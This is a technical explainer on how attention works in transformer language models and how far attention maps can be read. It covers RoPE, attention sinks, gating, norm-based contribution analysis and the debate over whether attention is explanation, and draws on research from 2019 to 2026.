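Without the scaling step, the scores would be 4, 2 and 0, and "Sally" would get a weight of 0.867. The effect grows with the number of entries in the vectors. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With 64 entries, its typical size is about 8. Scores that large would often push nearly all the weight onto one position. The softmax would then barely respond to small changes in the scores, leaving the model little to learn from.

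The mask makes no difference at "again", the last position. At "smiled", it sets the weight on "again" to exactly zero. Models need the mask because they train on all the positions of a text at once. Without it, a head at "smiled" could copy the token that the model is supposed to predict there.

Vaswani and colleagues described joining the outputs of a layer's heads end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own matrix $W_O$ and adding up the results, so one can study a head on its own.

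### Why a weight is always relative

Adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged. If the number is $c$, each exponential is multiplied by $e^c$, and so is their total:

$$\frac{e^{s_j + c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_j}}{e^c \sum_k e^{s_k}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Only the differences between scores affect the weights, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same weights as 102, 101 and 100, or −8, −9 and −10. Each point of difference multiplies the ratio of two weights by about 2.72. A weight of 0.665 can therefore mean that "Sally" matched the query well, or that it matched badly and everything else matched worse.

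A position's weight can also change when its own score stays the same. If the score of "Sally" rises from 2 to 3, the weight of "smiled" falls from 0.245 to 0.114. If the text contains ten more tokens, each with a score of 0, the weight of "Sally" falls from 0.665 to 0.350. Comparing weights between a short prompt and a long one is therefore risky. Comparing scores instead doesn't solve the problem because, as Elhage and colleagues note, scores are not comparable between queries and there is no clearly right way to normalise them.

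The competition comes from the softmax. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) also tried a sigmoid, which converts each score to a weight separately, for tasks where it makes sense for several items to have high weights at once. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would then give weights of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, and raising one score would not change the other weights. With a softmax, a head's weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant, and much of the weight often goes to the first token, the attention sink discussed in the next section.

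### Where a head attends and what it writes

Substituting the matrices into the formula separates the two circuits that Elhage and colleagues identified. If $x_i$ is the residual stream vector at position $i$, written as a row, and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, then

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{x_i\,(W_Q W_K^{T})\,x_j^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\; x_j\,(W_V W_O)$$

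The product $W_Q W_K^T$ belongs to the QK circuit, and $W_V W_O$ belongs to the OV circuit. In this basic form, the individual queries and keys are only intermediate results. If we doubled every query and halved every key, all the scores would stay the same, so we learn little from the size of a query on its own.

The separation has a visible effect in models with a single attention layer. A head in such a model can raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". But Elhage and colleagues found that a head that does both must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because "in" and "at" affect only how much weight goes to "keep". Once a position attends to "keep", what the head writes depends on "keep" alone, so it promotes both words in either case.

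Many OV circuits in these small models copy tokens. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to raise the probability of whatever token they attended to. Elhage and colleagues inferred this from the eigenvalues of each OV matrix, which summarize the matrix. They regard this as strong evidence but not proof.

In models with more than one layer, an earlier head's output can change where a later head attends, by entering its query or key, or what it passes on, by entering its value. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, depend on this kind of link between heads.

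### How word order enters the scores

The dot products alone don't depend on the order of the tokens. If two earlier tokens swapped places but kept the same vectors, each would keep the same weight. The mask gives the model some indirect information about position, since later positions have more tokens to attend to, but most models also encode position explicitly.

Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to the starting vector at each position, with wavelengths from about 6 to 63,000 tokens. Position vectors learned in training worked almost equally well. Google's T5 instead adds to each attention score a learned number that depends on how far apart the two tokens are. According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), the most common method is now rotary positional encoding (RoPE), also called rotary embeddings.

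RoPE changes the queries and keys just before the head matches them. It splits each of them into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by a fixed angle for every position in the text. An arrow at position 6 turns by six steps and one at position 14 by fourteen. The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and the angle between them, so what matters is the difference of eight steps and not the positions themselves. If $R$ is the rotation for one step, the score becomes

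$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{q_i\, R^{\,j-i}\, k_j^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The QK circuit then has a different matrix for each distance, $W_Q R^{\,j-i} W_K^T$. The values don't rotate, so the OV circuit doesn't change.

Each pair of numbers turns at its own speed. In the standard version, the fastest turns by one radian per token, about 57 degrees, and the slowest by about a ten-thousandth of a radian. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) explains how a head can use the fast pairs to attend to a particular distance. The table shows the dot product for the fastest pair when both arrows have length 1. In the middle column, the query and key point the same way before RoPE turns them. In the right-hand column, the head has learned a query that is one step out of line with the key.

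| Distance back | Query and key aligned | Query one step out of line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 1 token | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 2 tokens | −0.42 | 0.54 |
| 3 tokens | −0.99 | −0.42 |
| 7 tokens | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The right-hand column favours the previous token, whatever that token is. The value at seven tokens is also high because the arrow has nearly completed a full turn. Pairs that turn at other speeds can separate the two distances, and longer vectors make the preference sharper.

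Barbero and colleagues found heads that work much like this in Google's Gemma 7B, including one in the first layer that attends to the previous token and one in the last layer that attends to its own position. They also prove that a head without any positional encoding can't produce such patterns. Most heads in Gemma rely mainly on the slow pairs, which the researchers suspect carry meaning. An arrow in the slowest pair turns by a tenth of a radian over 1,000 tokens, which lowers the dot product of two aligned arrows by only 0.5%. The evidence that heads rely on slow pairs is the average length of the arrows in ten Shakespeare quotations, which limits how much each pair can affect a score but doesn't measure its actual effect.

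Barbero and colleagues dispute the common explanation that RoPE succeeds because it makes attention fade with distance. They prove that for any query and any distance, some key gives the highest score at exactly that distance. Attention fades when a query and key start out pointing the same way, but a pair that starts out pointing in different directions can match better as the distance grows. So a large weight on a nearby token may come from the token's position, its content or both, and a large weight on a distant token doesn't require an especially strong match in content. Replacing the nearby word with an unrelated one is a quick way to check whether the attention head responds to position alone.

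### Early catalogues of head patterns

A model with 16 layers and 32 heads per layer produces 512 attention patterns for each text. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the first position has one weight, the second has two, and so on, for a total of 500,500 weights in each pattern and about 256 million across all the patterns. Nobody can read that many, so researchers began to look for heads whose patterns were easy to describe.

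Clark and colleagues computed attention patterns for the 144 heads of BERT in 2019. On average, four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one, which is possible because BERT attends in both directions. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention so widely that no word received more than about 10%. Others attended mainly to the separator between passages. In one of these, direct objects attended to their verbs, while words that were not nouns mostly attended to the separator. Clark and colleagues suspected that heads attend to the separator when their usual function doesn't apply.

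The most striking results concerned grammar. The researchers treated the word that received the most attention as the head's prediction and compared it with grammatical annotations of newspaper text. For each grammatical relation, the table gives the accuracy of the best head and of a simple rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance.

| Relation | Best head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
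| Determiner ("the" to its noun) | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessive to its noun | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The first two rows are impressive because nobody had trained BERT on grammatical labels. The bottom row shows that no single head tracked grammar in general. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head barely beat the fixed rule. One head was also fairly good at linking expressions that refer to the same thing. It chose a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 69% for a small rule-based system.

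*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) measured how much attention each head in the smallest GPT-2 gave to different parts of speech. It excluded attention to the first token, which made up 57% of the total. In one head, nouns received 43% of the remaining attention, compared with an average of 21% across heads. The five heads that attended most to determiners were all in the first four layers, and the five that attended most to proper nouns were all in the last three.

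Clark and colleagues also measured what share of each head's attention connected grammatically related words. The highest share, 42%, belonged to a head that almost always attended to the previous token and hardly varied with the text. Neighbouring tokens in their sample were grammatically related 42% of the time, so the head could reach that figure without responding to grammar. Someone who saw only that figure could have called it a syntax head. A linguistic label for a head means little until its attention pattern has been compared with a simpler rule, as it was here.

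### What can be read in current models

BERT and the early GPT-2 models had full attention in every layer, with separate queries, keys and values for every head. That design is now rare. *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, by the machine-learning researcher Raschka, lists 101 model entries, from GPT-2 to releases from August 2026. Only three use this design as their main mechanism, though one model can have several entries.

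| Design | Entries | What it does to the attention map |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped queries and close relatives | 65 | Each query head has its own pattern, but groups of heads share keys and values |
| Sliding windows mixed with global layers | 27 | Weights in the windowed layers are zero beyond a fixed distance |
| Multi-head latent attention | 24 | Each head has its own pattern, but the model stores keys and values in compressed form |
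| Linear attention mixed with other attention | 15 | The linear layers have no softmax weights |
| Mamba or mLSTM layers | 7 | These layers have no softmax weights |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | 6 | Weights are zero for tokens that a selection step leaves out |

Grouped queries change how to read an attention pattern the least. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Inkling 2 Mini, released in November 2026, has 24 query heads in each layer but only eight sets of keys and values. Each layer still produces 24 patterns, but three heads share each set, so changing one key can alter three patterns. The model also runs its middle 12 layers three times for every token. Its 24 layers therefore give 48 rounds of attention, and a pattern's caption must give the pass as well as the layer and head.

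Sliding windows strictly limit which tokens a head can attend to. The windows in recent models range from 128 to 2,048 tokens. In a base model that Marin released in November 2026, 36 layers have a window of 2,048 tokens and 12 global layers attend to the whole text. A token 5,000 positions back gets zero weight in the 36 windowed layers however relevant it is, though its information can still arrive through the global layers or in several shorter steps. In this model, as in several others from 2026, only the windowed layers use RoPE and the global layers have no positional encoding, so the distance between tokens can directly affect attention scores only in the windowed layers.

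Sparse attention instead selects tokens based on the text. In DeepSeek's version, a small additional component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the main heads attend only to those it selects, typically up to 2,048. This limit has no effect on a 1,000-token prompt, but with a million tokens, each position can attend to at most about 0.2% of the text. Anyone explaining a zero weight therefore has to determine whether the softmax gave the token a negligible weight or the indexer had already excluded it. Some models also reuse one layer's selection in the layers that follow, so similar patterns in neighbouring layers may partly come from a shared selection.

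Linear attention removes the pattern. The technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a variant called Kimi Delta Attention. The layer keeps a memory of fixed size instead of a key and a value for every token. For each new token, it retrieves what the memory already holds under that token's key, compares this with the new value and stores the difference, while older information gradually decays. The layer uses no softmax, so it produces no set of weights that sums to one. Expanding the calculation still gives coefficients for how much each earlier value adds to the current output. But these can be negative and have no fixed total, so colouring them like an attention map would be misleading.

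The Chinese lab Moonshot uses this method in most of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that it released in July 2026. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention, 24 layers of multi-head latent attention and 96 heads. Only the 24 latent attention layers produce softmax patterns, 2,304 in total. The successor released in November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also applies sparse selection in those 24 layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) explains that Kimi K3 also replaces the plain running total of the residual stream with a weighted combination of earlier layers' outputs, so it has a second set of attention weights, over layers instead of tokens. Many recent models also scale each head's output with a gate, which affects how much a given weight counts.

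Even in layers with ordinary softmax attention, the software may never store the full table of weights. For a million tokens, a single pattern would contain about 500 billion weights, which would take up a terabyte at two bytes each. Fast attention programs such as FlashAttention instead work through the keys and values in blocks and keep only running totals. They rely on the fact that subtracting the same number from every score leaves the weights unchanged. In the example above, the program could subtract 2 from every score and start with "Sally" and "smiled", whose exponentials add up to 1.368. It then adds 0.135 for "again" to get 1.503, so the largest weight is 1/1.503, or 0.665, as before. The program also keeps a running sum of the values, each multiplied by its exponential, and divides it by the same total. The head's output is therefore the same apart from rounding.

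To see the attention weights, a researcher has to either switch to a slower program that stores them or save the queries and keys and recompute the weights of interest. Explaining one prediction usually requires only the last row of the pattern. For a million tokens, that row takes a million dot products per head, which is manageable. The recomputation has to include the model's own positional encoding, window and selection step, or it will produce the pattern of a slightly different model.

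Outsiders cannot compute attention patterns for closed models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. The public interfaces return text, and sometimes token probabilities, but no queries, keys or attention weights. Kamath and colleagues could study attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku because they worked at Anthropic. Others can ask a closed model which words it attended to, but the answer is generated text, not a reading of its attention weights. They can also run the same prompt through an open-weight model and inspect its attention patterns, but these may not match the closed model's.

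## Telling attention weight apart from contribution

Each position's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight multiplied by its transformed value, which is the value vector multiplied by $W_O$. An attention map shows only the weights.

A large weight may mean little for three common reasons. The transformed value may be very short, the position may be an attention sink, or the position may hold information that came from other words.

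### Large weights on short vectors

Take the weights from the earlier example, "Sally smiled again", and suppose the transformed values have these lengths:

| Position | Weight | Length of transformed value | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sally" | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "smiled" | 0.245 | 2.0 | 0.49 |
| "again" | 0.090 | 1.0 | 0.09 |

"Sally" would be the brightest cell in the attention map, but "smiled" contributes about seven times as much.

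Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the last column instead of the weight, which they call norm-based analysis ("norm" is another word for length). For a head at position $i$, the contribution of position $j$ has length

$$\|A_{ij}\, f(x_j)\| = A_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|, \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

where $b_V$ is a constant vector that some models add to every value. The calculation needs nothing beyond what the model already computes.

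They applied it to BERT on the same 992 Wikipedia passages Clark and colleagues had used. Within a head, the lengths of the transformed values typically varied by about 22% around their average. The vectors tended to be shorter where the weights were larger, which made the weights a worse guide to contribution than if the lengths had varied at random. For the marker that separates passages, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, on a scale where −1 means that one always falls as the other rises. It was −0.34 for the marker at the start of the text, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. The separator therefore contributed little, although it dominated the attention maps of BERT's middle layers. This fits Clark and colleagues' suspicion that heads attend to the separator when they are idle.

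Rarer words also had longer transformed values (rank correlation 0.75), while attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency (0.06). BERT thus reduces the contribution of common words like "the" mainly through their shorter values, which an attention map doesn't show.

Translation provides a better test, because human annotators can say which words correspond. Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English Transformers and compared the alignments from attention with human ones. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using contributions. Two standard alignment programs scored 28.4% and 21.0%. The choice of which English word to match the attention to made more difference than the choice between weights and contributions. When the system has just written "a" and is about to write "student", early layers attend to "ein" and later layers to "Schüler".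 With weights, matching the attention to the word just written instead of the next one cut the best layer's error rate from 47.7% to 29.8%.

Length is also an incomplete measure, because it leaves out direction. If two positions contribute (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0) and a third contributes (0, 0.1), the two long contributions cancel and the output comes entirely from the short one. Length also doesn't show whether a contribution raises or lowers the logit for "Sally". The direct effect on that logit is the dot product of the contribution with the stored vector for "Sally", with the normalisation held fixed. Finally, length includes any vector that all the transformed values share. Because the weights sum to one, that vector reaches the output whichever position gets the weight, so the length it adds to each contribution doesn't show which token mattered.

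*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) showed that different weights can even produce exactly the same output. For example, if three positions have transformed values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 give an output of (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The third position has the largest weight in the first case and no weight in the second. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so for any text of more than 65 tokens, there are generally infinitely many sets of weights that give the same output.

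Brunner and colleagues therefore removed the part of the weights that cancels out and called the rest effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, this removed the peak on the separator. Effective weights can be negative, so they can't be treated as shares. For texts of up to 64 tokens, the correction generally changes nothing, even when some value vectors are very short. The result means that a large weight may have made no difference to the output, but it doesn't make the real weights arbitrary, because the model computed one particular set.

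### Attention sinks

In "Sally smiled again", "Sally" is also the first token, and most language models give the first token a large weight whatever that token is. Vig and Belinkov called this "null attention" in 2019. The current name, "attention sink", comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) by Xiao, Tian and colleagues, who noticed the effect while trying to run models on endless text.

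To save memory, the researchers kept only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. When they kept the most recent 1,024 tokens of a book, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a perplexity of 5,158. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Keeping the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model's performance depended on having tokens in those positions but hardly on which tokens they were.

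The softmax explains why deleting a sink does so much damage. If the first token has a weight of 0.8, the remaining weights add up to 0.2, and without the first token the softmax multiplies each of them by five. If the first token's value was close to zero, the head's output also becomes five times as large. The damage varied between models, and the perplexity of Falcon 7B rose only from about 12 to 18.

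*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) examines the conditions under which sinks form. It counts a head as having a sink if the head gives the first token an average weight above 0.3. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% had one on random tokens. Even a model with 14 million parameters had sinks. Further training to follow instructions made little difference, so the researchers looked for the cause in the original training.

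They trained small models of about 60 million parameters and found that sinks appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps. Sinks were weaker with low learning rates and disappeared when there was too little training data. Without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, 15% of heads had sinks. A fairly strong setting raised this to 41%, and an extreme setting removed the sinks but also ruined the model.

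Gu and colleagues also found that in Llama 3, the first position has a very large residual stream vector but unusually small keys and values. The first token still gets high attention scores in almost any text because its key points in nearly the same direction as most queries, but its small value adds little to the output.

### Why models form sinks

One explanation is that a sink lets a head do nothing. A head with no relevant token to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere, and a position with a tiny value vector is the least disruptive place. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that fits this explanation well. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector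 and the start marker has the shortest.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a model has to work this way for a simple task. Each sequence begins with a marker that carries no content, and one later token is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, leaving out the marker. Everywhere else after the marker, it must output zero. For a model with one softmax attention layer, the argument goes as follows:

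1. Suppose the model puts substantial weight on content tokens at a position where it should output zero.
2. The transformed values of those tokens must then be close to zero, or the output would not be.
3. At the trigger, the model has to build an average of such tokens from the same transformed values.
4. Vectors close to zero can't supply that average, so the weight in step 1 must have gone to the marker.

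As the permitted error shrinks, the weight on the marker approaches one at every position except the trigger. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also constructed a model with ReLU attention that solves the task with no weight on the marker. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one. The softmax therefore makes the sink necessary in this task, but the proof doesn't establish that sinks in language models come from tasks of this kind.

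Evidence from trained language models supports this. Gu and colleagues found no sinks in models of up to one billion parameters that used sigmoid attention without normalisation. But giving attention heads an explicit way to contribute nothing doesn't always stop a model from depending on its first tokens. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with an extra 1 in the softmax denominator, which has the same effect as a permanent extra token with a key and value of zero. The model's perplexity was still 29,214 without its first tokens.

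Another explanation is that sinks slow down the mixing of information. Each attention layer blends vectors from different positions, and too much blending makes them hard to tell apart. A head that attends mostly to a sink adds little to the blend. Barbero and colleagues predicted that larger models and models trained on longer texts would need stronger sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads put an average weight above 0.8 on the start marker in the model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. The team also trained small models on sequences of different lengths, keeping the total amount of text the same. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and common at much greater lengths.

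The relation to size is less clear in other work. Gu and colleagues, who used a lower threshold of 0.3, found that larger models had more sinks in only one of five model families.

Barbero and colleagues also changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the effect spread. It spread much further when they removed the start marker. This is direct evidence that the marker limits mixing, but removing it may also disrupt the model in other ways. In small models that always had the marker in training, removing it almost eliminated the sink but also raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spread in Gemma could come from a similar general loss of performance.

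The need to put weight somewhere doesn't explain why it goes to the first token. Xiao and colleagues attribute the first token's weight to the causal mask, which lets every later position attend to that token but lets few positions attend to a late one. Gu and colleagues found support for this explanation. When they trained models in which all positions could attend to the first few tokens, sinks appeared among those tokens and not only on the first.

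Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, go further and argue that processing text in order is enough to give the first token special influence. They studied Mamba, which has no softmax attention, and proved that in a simplified version the vectors of later tokens almost always converge on the direction of the first token's vector or its opposite. In a real seven-billion-parameter Mamba model, concentration on the first token increased with depth. But Ran-Milo cites earlier work that found no sinks in Mamba-based models. Mamba has no attention weights, so the disagreement may partly come from what each study measured instead.

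These explanations are compatible. The softmax could create the need for a sink, the causal mask could determine its position, and reduced mixing could make it more useful in large models. Nobody has measured how much each matters in a large language model.

### How GPT-2 produces its sink

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) identifies the parts of the smallest GPT-2 that produce its sink, which is a separate question from why training leads to one. This model adds a learned vector for each position to the starting vectors, and a constant vector, the query bias, to every query. The first layer's MLP turns the vector for position 1 into one with a few very large entries. The key matrices convert those entries into a key that closely matches the query bias. Since every query includes the bias, every position gives position 1 a high score.

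The researchers tested this by changing one part at a time on 300 short pieces of ordinary text, mathematics and code. The table shows the average attention weight on position 1 in layers 4 to 11, from positions in the second half of each text.

| Change | Weight on position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Remove the first token's own starting vector | 56.1% |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 1.7% |
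| Remove the query bias | 25.1% |
| Skip all MLPs | 28.3% |
| Block the three key inputs with the enormous entries | 36.7% |
| Block three random key inputs | 56.3% |

The first word's position vector is essential to the attention sink, but the word itself makes practically no difference. Without the other parts, the sink is weaker but doesn't disappear.

Other models must produce sinks differently, because many have no query bias or no position vectors. When Gu and colleagues gave models a single repeated token, 62% of the heads in a large GPT-2 still had sinks, but none did in the Llama and Mistral models. Llama and Mistral encode position only by rotating queries and keys, so the repeated tokens all have the same residual stream vector and none stands out. A way of removing sinks from one design may therefore fail in another, as Ran-Milo and colleagues point out.

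### What gating changes

If heads attend to sinks to avoid changing the output, another way to do that should make sinks unnecessary. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of gate in models with 15 billion parameters. A gate multiplies each number in a head's output by a factor between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the vector at the current position.

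Without a gate, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across layers, and 83% in one layer. With the gate, these figures fell to 4.8% and 4%. Weaker versions of the gate had less effect:

| Gate | Average attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| A factor for every number in each head's output | 4.8% |
| One factor per head | 7.3% |
| The same factors for all heads | 30.1% |
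| A gate on the values instead of the output | 29.7% |
| Learned factors that don't depend on the text | 36.4% |
| Factors that can't fall below 0.5 | 45.1% |

The sink nearly disappeared only when each head had a gate that could shrink its output almost to zero, depending on the current token. It barely changed when the gate could at most halve the output. This is strong evidence that sinks let heads contribute nothing. Gating the value vectors reduced the largest activations in the residual stream from about 1,053 to 125 but left much of the sink in place, so a sink doesn't require such extreme activations.

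The result may not hold for every model. In models with about one million parameters, Rizwan and colleagues found that gating did not reproduce the effect, but changing the training objective alone removed almost all of the sink. They caution that results from models this small don't predict what happens in large ones.

Gating makes attention maps look more informative because it moves weight from the first token to the rest of the text. But a gated head can put nearly all its weight on "Sally" and then multiply its output by a factor close to zero. In the best-performing version, the factors averaged 0.116. Finding a position's contribution in such a model requires applying the gate to its weighted value before multiplying by $W_O$.

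### Recognising a sink

The simplest test is to put an unrelated sentence in front of the text and run the model again. If the large weight moves with "Sally", the head is probably responding to the word or its neighbours. If the weight stays on position 1, which now holds a different word, "Sally" was only acting as a sink. The test doesn't work if the software adds a start marker, because the marker, not "Sally", is then always in the first position and is usually the sink.

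Sinks can also occur later in the text, on words that carry little meaning, so leaving out the first column doesn't always remove them. A position is likely to be a sink if it receives a large weight from nearly every later position and has a small transformed value. The weight on a sink is still useful because it indicates how inactive the head is. A head that puts 0.95 of its weight on the sink in one text and 0.10 in another is probably doing something in the second text that it isn't doing in the first.

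### Positions that hold more than their own word

Even a position with a large weight and a large contribution may not show that the model used the token at that position, because after the first layer its vector may mix information from many tokens. Brunner and colleagues criticised many earlier studies for treating attention between such mixtures as attention between words. They also objected to adding up the attention a position receives across layers, since the position may hold a different mixture in each one.

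One study measured how much of the original word survives in BERT's vectors, using 21,723 tokens from a collection of sentence pairs. For each layer, the researchers trained a function to turn a position's vector back into its starting vector, then checked whether the closest match in the text was the right token. Tokens remained largely identifiable, though less so in later layers. The researchers also measured how much each input token contributed to a vector, using gradients, which estimate how much the vector would change if the token changed slightly. A position's own token contributed less with depth but usually remained the largest single contributor.

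The largest contributor can still be a small part of the total. If a position's own token accounts for 20% of its vector and 40 other tokens account for 2% each, its own token contributes ten times as much as any other, but 80% of the vector comes from the other tokens. The context in BERT's vectors came mostly from nearby tokens, so a highlighted word is often a better guide to which part of the sentence mattered than to which exact word did.

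Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) draw a harsher conclusion in *LLMs Explain't*. They tried to study how attention heads relate words such as "Labradoodle" and "dog", but gave up on the method because they found that positions no longer corresponded to their tokens by the middle layers. They report that the similarity between a position's vector and its starting vector "dropped substantially". They also shuffled the tokens' vectors, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the resulting attention maps still looked linguistically structured.

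The second finding is a useful warning about judging maps by eye, but the paper gives almost no numbers for its attention experiments and doesn't report how far the similarity fell or how the researchers decided that a map looked structured. A fall in similarity is also weak evidence that a token's identity has been lost. A layer can rotate a vector away from its starting direction without losing any of its information, and the functions that Brunner and colleagues trained could still recover most tokens. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, points out that the residual stream also lets each token keep its own identity for longer.

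The main reply to the objection is that mixing can be traced and corrected for. Because the residual stream is a running total, one can calculate how much an earlier head moved directly from "Aunt" to "Sally". Methods that combine all layers into one score per input token rely on the same idea. The MLPs make this harder because they transform the mixture in ways that don't split neatly into a share for each token. Gradients can account for the MLPs, but they describe only the effect of very small changes.

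Mixing can also be part of the explanation, as when a head attends to a word like "a" because an earlier layer has stored other information there. To check for this in the Aunt Sally text, one could change the first "Aunt" to another single-token word, such as "Uncle", and compare what the "Sally" position contributes to the head at the end of the text in the two versions, using the original attention weights both times. "Sally" itself hasn't changed, so any difference in its contribution must come from information about the earlier word.

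## Testing whether attention weights explain a prediction

Weights and contributions describe what one head does, but they don't show whether an attention map identifies the words responsible for the model's final output. Several groups of researchers tested this in 2019. Two of their papers have titles that contradict each other, but the researchers disagreed more about what to conclude from the measurements than about the measurements themselves.

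Most of the experiments used recurrent networks with one attention layer, not Transformers. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector as it goes. These networks usually read in both directions, so the vector $h_j$ for word $j$ reflects the words on both sides of it. The attention layer gives each word one weight, and a classifier turns the weighted sum of the vectors into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. With two classes, the probability of one of them is

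$$p = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_j \alpha_j h_j\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j s_j\Big), \qquad s_j = \theta \cdot h_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the weight on word $j$, $\theta$ is a vector that the classifier learns, and $\sigma$ (the sigmoid) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The score $s_j$ is what the prediction would depend on if word $j$ had all the weight. Each text has a single row of weights, so nobody has to choose among hundreds of heads.

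### Comparing weights with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with two other ways of scoring words. The gradient estimates how much the prediction would change if a word's input changed slightly. They calculated it with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out deletes the word and measures how much the prediction actually changes. To compare two rankings of the words, they used Kendall's τ, which checks every pair of words:

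$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.34 means that the two rankings agree on 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The table shows average values for some of the tasks. Where a task has two values, there is one for each predicted class.

| Task | Gradient, recurrent network | Gradient, words processed separately | Leave-one-out, recurrent network |
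|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST) | 0.34, 0.36 | 0.61, 0.60 | 0.27, 0.32 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 0.44, 0.43 | 0.67, 0.68 | 0.34, 0.34 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.07, 0.21 | 0.79, 0.75 | 0.06, 0.20 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.41, 0.45 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

In the recurrent networks, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

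A low correlation between attention and another measure counts against attention only if the other measure is right, and Jain and Wallace said they did not regard theirs as ground truth. The review *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reports that *Order in the Court* (2021) found only slight agreement among several established explanation methods, including attention, and concluded that agreement should not be a criterion for judging them.

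Attention and gradients largely agree when each word has its own vector, but they agree much less when the network mixes the words first. This difference between the two kinds of network is harder to dismiss, because it appears with the same measure on the same texts. It also fits Brunner and colleagues' warning about treating mixed vectors as words.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also changed the weights directly. They kept the vectors $h_j$, shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. In many texts, this change was small even though one word had received most of the weight.

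They then searched for the most different set of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged:

$$\text{maximise } \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\alpha)\big) \le 0.01$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the distance between two sets of attention weights. It is 0 if the sets are identical and about 0.69 if no word has weight in both. The total variation distance (TVD) measures the change in the output probabilities. For question answering, the researchers allowed a change of up to 0.05.

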